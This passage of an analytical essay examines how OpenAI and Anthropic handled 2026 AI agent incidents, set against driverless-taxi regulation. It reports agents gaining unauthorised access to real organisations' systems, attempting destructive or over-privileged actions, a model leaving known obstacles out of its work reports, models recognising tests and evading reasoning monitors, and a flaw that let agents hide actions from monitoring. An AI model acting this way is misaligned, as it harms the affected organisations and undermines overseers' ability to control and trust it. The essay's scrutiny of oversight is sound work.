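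The prices show what was at risk on each task. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40. According to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), Astra's price had just fallen by 20% and Sol's had not changed since GPT-6.1. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have cost $10 and $50, five times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol.

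| A task that costs $3 on GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|
| Customer stays on GPT-6 Astra | $3.00 |
| Customer uses GPT-6.1 Sol instead | $0.60 |
| Customer waits for GPT-6.2 Astra | $2.40, later |

The table assumes that each model uses the same number of tokens. OpenAI lost the most revenue from customers who chose Sol because the better GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, and none from customers who didn't change what they were doing. It also lost revenue from any extra unattended work that Astra would have encouraged, which no published figure covers.

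### What the replacement was like

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared just days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The debut and the fundraising gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to have a new flagship model on the market.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". One of the two reasons OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was how the model reported its work to the user. OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a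 closely related respect.

That doesn't show the company lowered its standard. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse on reporting, and its habit of exceeding its authority was probably the more serious fault. OpenAI hasn't published the two models' scores side by side, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard its predecessor missed or was held to a lower one.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognises tests can score well on them without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed both results, which a company trying to hide bad findings would not have done. OpenAI's launch page for customers, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with professional work and lower costs.

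Outsiders learned of some other failures slowly. According to UA.News, an OpenAI agent researching health spending got into Australian government systems on 18 June, and the Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report it. OpenAI may have taken that long to notice. It has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Either way, businesses spent the summer deciding how much freedom to give OpenAI's agents without knowing about these incidents.

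### Anthropic tightens its tests and loosens its product

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during its own misconfigured tests, in some cases as early as April. Eight days later it announced auto mode as the default for most Claude Code subscribers. By 31 August, as it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Four weeks later, auto mode also became the default for Enterprise customers.

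Anthropic has a reasonable defence of these decisions, though they look contradictory. In a hacking test, the developer asks the model to attack something, and the danger is that it attacks the wrong target. In coding sessions, Anthropic argues that auto mode replaces prompts that many users ignored or had switched off, so delaying it until the company had fixed its test environments would have left those users with less protection.

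Anthropic also accepts the same risk itself, since auto mode is the default for all Claude Code use inside the company. It described three actions that the check blocked there. One would have published an internal report on a public site, another would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors, and the third would have granted full administrative control when the task needed only read access to billing. The agent attempted all three even at the company that built it. Because the check has an appreciable miss rate, some such attempts will get through.

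The defence is weakest in addressing the kind of failure in the July disclosures, where models acted on systems that nobody had meant to include. Auto mode performed worst in the tests where the limits of the user's permission were unclear. An agent that misjudges the limits of a test might also misjudge the limits of a customer's vague instruction. The August announcement didn't mention the July incidents or explain why they had no bearing on the new default.

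The pattern also fits the commercial incentives. Anthropic tightened control over its research, where no customer would notice, and loosened control over the product people pay for. It changed the Enterprise default about three weeks later than planned, but it didn't publicly connect the delay with the pause, and the cloud companies that also sell Claude may have been a bigger reason for the delay.

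Tests outside the companies found similar problems. UA.News reports that AISI, the British institute, recorded real actions that its researchers had not authorised in 10 of 122 test runs with agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI judged that some of the tasks had goals that were very hard or impossible to reach, and some agents responded by going outside the intended limits. The rate of about 8% therefore applies to difficult test conditions, although an agent left alone overnight will sometimes face an impossible task too.

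### Driverless taxis

Companies that replace taxi drivers with software face a similar decision, and some faced it earlier. A taxi with a safety driver costs at least as much to run as an ordinary one, so the business can make money only after the company judges the software good enough to remove the driver. The saving also depends on how many remote workers support the cars. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. If a remote worker and a driver both cost $20 an hour, remote help at that ratio costs about 47 cents per car per hour.

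Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors, had a much less favourable ratio. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that it employed about 1.5 support workers per vehicle. At $20 an hour each, they would cost $30 an hour per car, more than a driver. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Cruise's included other operations staff, and Cruise said that one remote assistant served 15 to 20 cars. Still, a company can remove the driver and keep paying for human supervision. A buyer who drops approval prompts and then hires staff to check the agent's finished work is in the same position.

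In April 2023 Cruise also reported, from its own study, that its cars had 54% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in comparable conditions. The study resembles Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with the average user and has a similar limit. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.3 people per 100 million miles driven, so a million miles can show that small collisions are less common but provides almost no evidence about the worst ones.

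In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Cruise kept its driverless service running for three more weeks, until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October after concluding that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in other states, although nobody there had ordered it to.

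The chief executive resigned that November. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The loss was far more than Cruise could have earned in those three weeks, so even a company that cared only about money should have stopped at once. Its managers evidently underestimated how badly the episode would end. An incentive to be careful works only if the people deciding can foresee the consequences of a failure, and optimism about the product makes them harder to foresee.

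Waymo moved more slowly and collected much more evidence. It opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In 2025 its own researchers reported that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. They compared Waymo's crash reports with public data, but outsiders can check much of their work because companies must report such crashes to the federal government. At the human rate, less than one death would be expected over that distance, so the study can't yet show that the cars reduce deaths.

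Part of what Elon Musk could earn as Tesla's chief executive depends on its robotaxis. In November 2025 shareholders approved an award for him of up to about 424 million shares, in twelve parts. One of the goals that can unlock a part is having one million robotaxis in commercial operation, provided that Tesla's market value also rises enough. In October 2025 Musk had told investors that he expected to remove the safety monitors from Tesla's cars in large parts of Austin, Texas, by the end of the year. In January 2026 the company started offering some rides there with nobody from Tesla in the car.

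Musk set the deadline before Tesla had results to justify it, as one would expect if money were influencing the company's judgment. But Tesla missed the deadline and began with a few cars, so either the safety evidence or the engineering had some effect on the launch.

Tesla's service in the San Francisco area used similar software, but in early 2026 its cars there still had a person in the driver's seat. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying the public, and Tesla held only the first. Texas had no such system when the Austin service began, though a law passed in 2025 requires state authorisation from 2026. Tesla had the same executive pay throughout, but removed the human in Texas and kept one in California. The difference in state rules explains this better than Tesla's beliefs about its software do.

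The California authorities could demand data from Cruise, compare it with the company's account and stop the service. No regulator has comparable power over AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves when to pause, for how long, and what evidence they need to resume. A taxi crash on a public road also has witnesses, while an agent's mistake may be visible only in its developer's logs.

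### Restraint or self-protection?

The pauses in 2026 could mean that developers give up income when they stop trusting their agents, or that they held back mainly when incidents had already made release dangerous for the company itself.

| Decision | What prompted it | Public before the decision? | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses its long-running model | Misbehaviour in internal use | No | Internal access, until OpenAI had added safeguards |
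| OpenAI pauses training in August | Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Yes | Training of models meant for release, for two weeks |
| Anthropic pauses work in August | Unauthorised access during its own tests | Yes | Outside hacking tests and riskier training, for several weeks |
| OpenAI halts tool use in September | Research model reached the internet | No | Training and internal use with tools, for 11 days |
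| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | No | A product due in October |

In three of the five cases, the developer acted on information that only it had, which counts against the idea that developers wait for bad publicity. But two of the three came after the Hugging Face breach, when customers, journalists and governments were watching OpenAI closely, and the third concerned a model that wasn't for sale. All of the pauses affected research, internal use or future sales, and none took away a product that customers were already paying for.

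OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra out of self-interest alone. If, to use invented figures, the delay cost it $300 million in sales and a serious public failure would have cost it $5 billion in lost customers, shelving the model made financial sense if the chance of such a failure was above 6%. The summer's incidents had surely raised OpenAI's estimate of that chance, and probably of the cost as well. VentureBeat's surveys suggest that buyers were also becoming warier of unreviewed changes at the time.

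An incident brings a developer publicity but also gives it evidence about its agents, so outsiders can't easily tell which one it is responding to. A developer that learns in July that its agents escape from tests should trust them less in August, even if it doesn't care about its reputation.

A better test would be a failure that the public couldn't see, in a product that was earning well. The public record contains few such cases, partly because companies have little reason to announce that they delayed a product, and even less to announce that they released one despite bad results. In the closest example, Anthropic returned automated runs to Manual mode, which restored an approval requirement in a product on sale. No public incident is known to have forced the change. It affected only customers who had not chosen a setting, so it probably cost very little.

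These decisions show that developers do not always put income first. OpenAI, for example, accepted delays and a 20% increase in the cost of the computing it monitors. The decisions do not show what a developer would do in a quieter year, when a favourable verdict would be profitable and a failure would be hard to trace.

### Earning autonomy, and who checks

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) proposes in its section on agents that an agent's autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". The developer would relax approval requirements as performance data justified it. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the report.

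The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example of that principle, since the model performed badly and OpenAI withheld the freedom it was meant to have. The long-running model's return to limited internal use also fits, although the evidence was a small set of replays. GPT-6.2 Astra fits less well, because test data can't show that a model has earned autonomy if the model can tell it is being tested.

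Auto mode only partly follows the principle. Anthropic collected performance data before it changed the setting, but those data cover the automated check's performance across many users, and a new customer's first session now begins in auto mode, before the agent has done anything for that customer. An employer that followed the principle would require approval at first and drop it for one class of action after another, as California does with its permits. Garner Health did something closer to the opposite. It made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees at once, though it kept approval for messages to other people.

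Under the principle, the developer would collect the data, interpret it and set the approval requirements. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that governance lags behind how companies grant and adjust autonomy. They also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't help enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

Both companies have promised a partial remedy. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. These evaluators could see results that the developer can otherwise choose whether to publish, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's scores. That would reduce the developer's control over the evidence, which Anthropic had when it tested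 auto mode. The developer would still control the release decision unless the evaluators could also delay a release, as California's permit system allows.

It is unclear whether either company has such evaluators in place. The nearest public example is a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They did the review earlier in 2026 and published the results on 22 October, according to The Straits Times. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Developers have little reason to publicise this kind of fault.

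OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified the fixes. As The Tribune reports it, OpenAI's case for restarting training on 1 October relied on tests by its own agents and on its own repairs.
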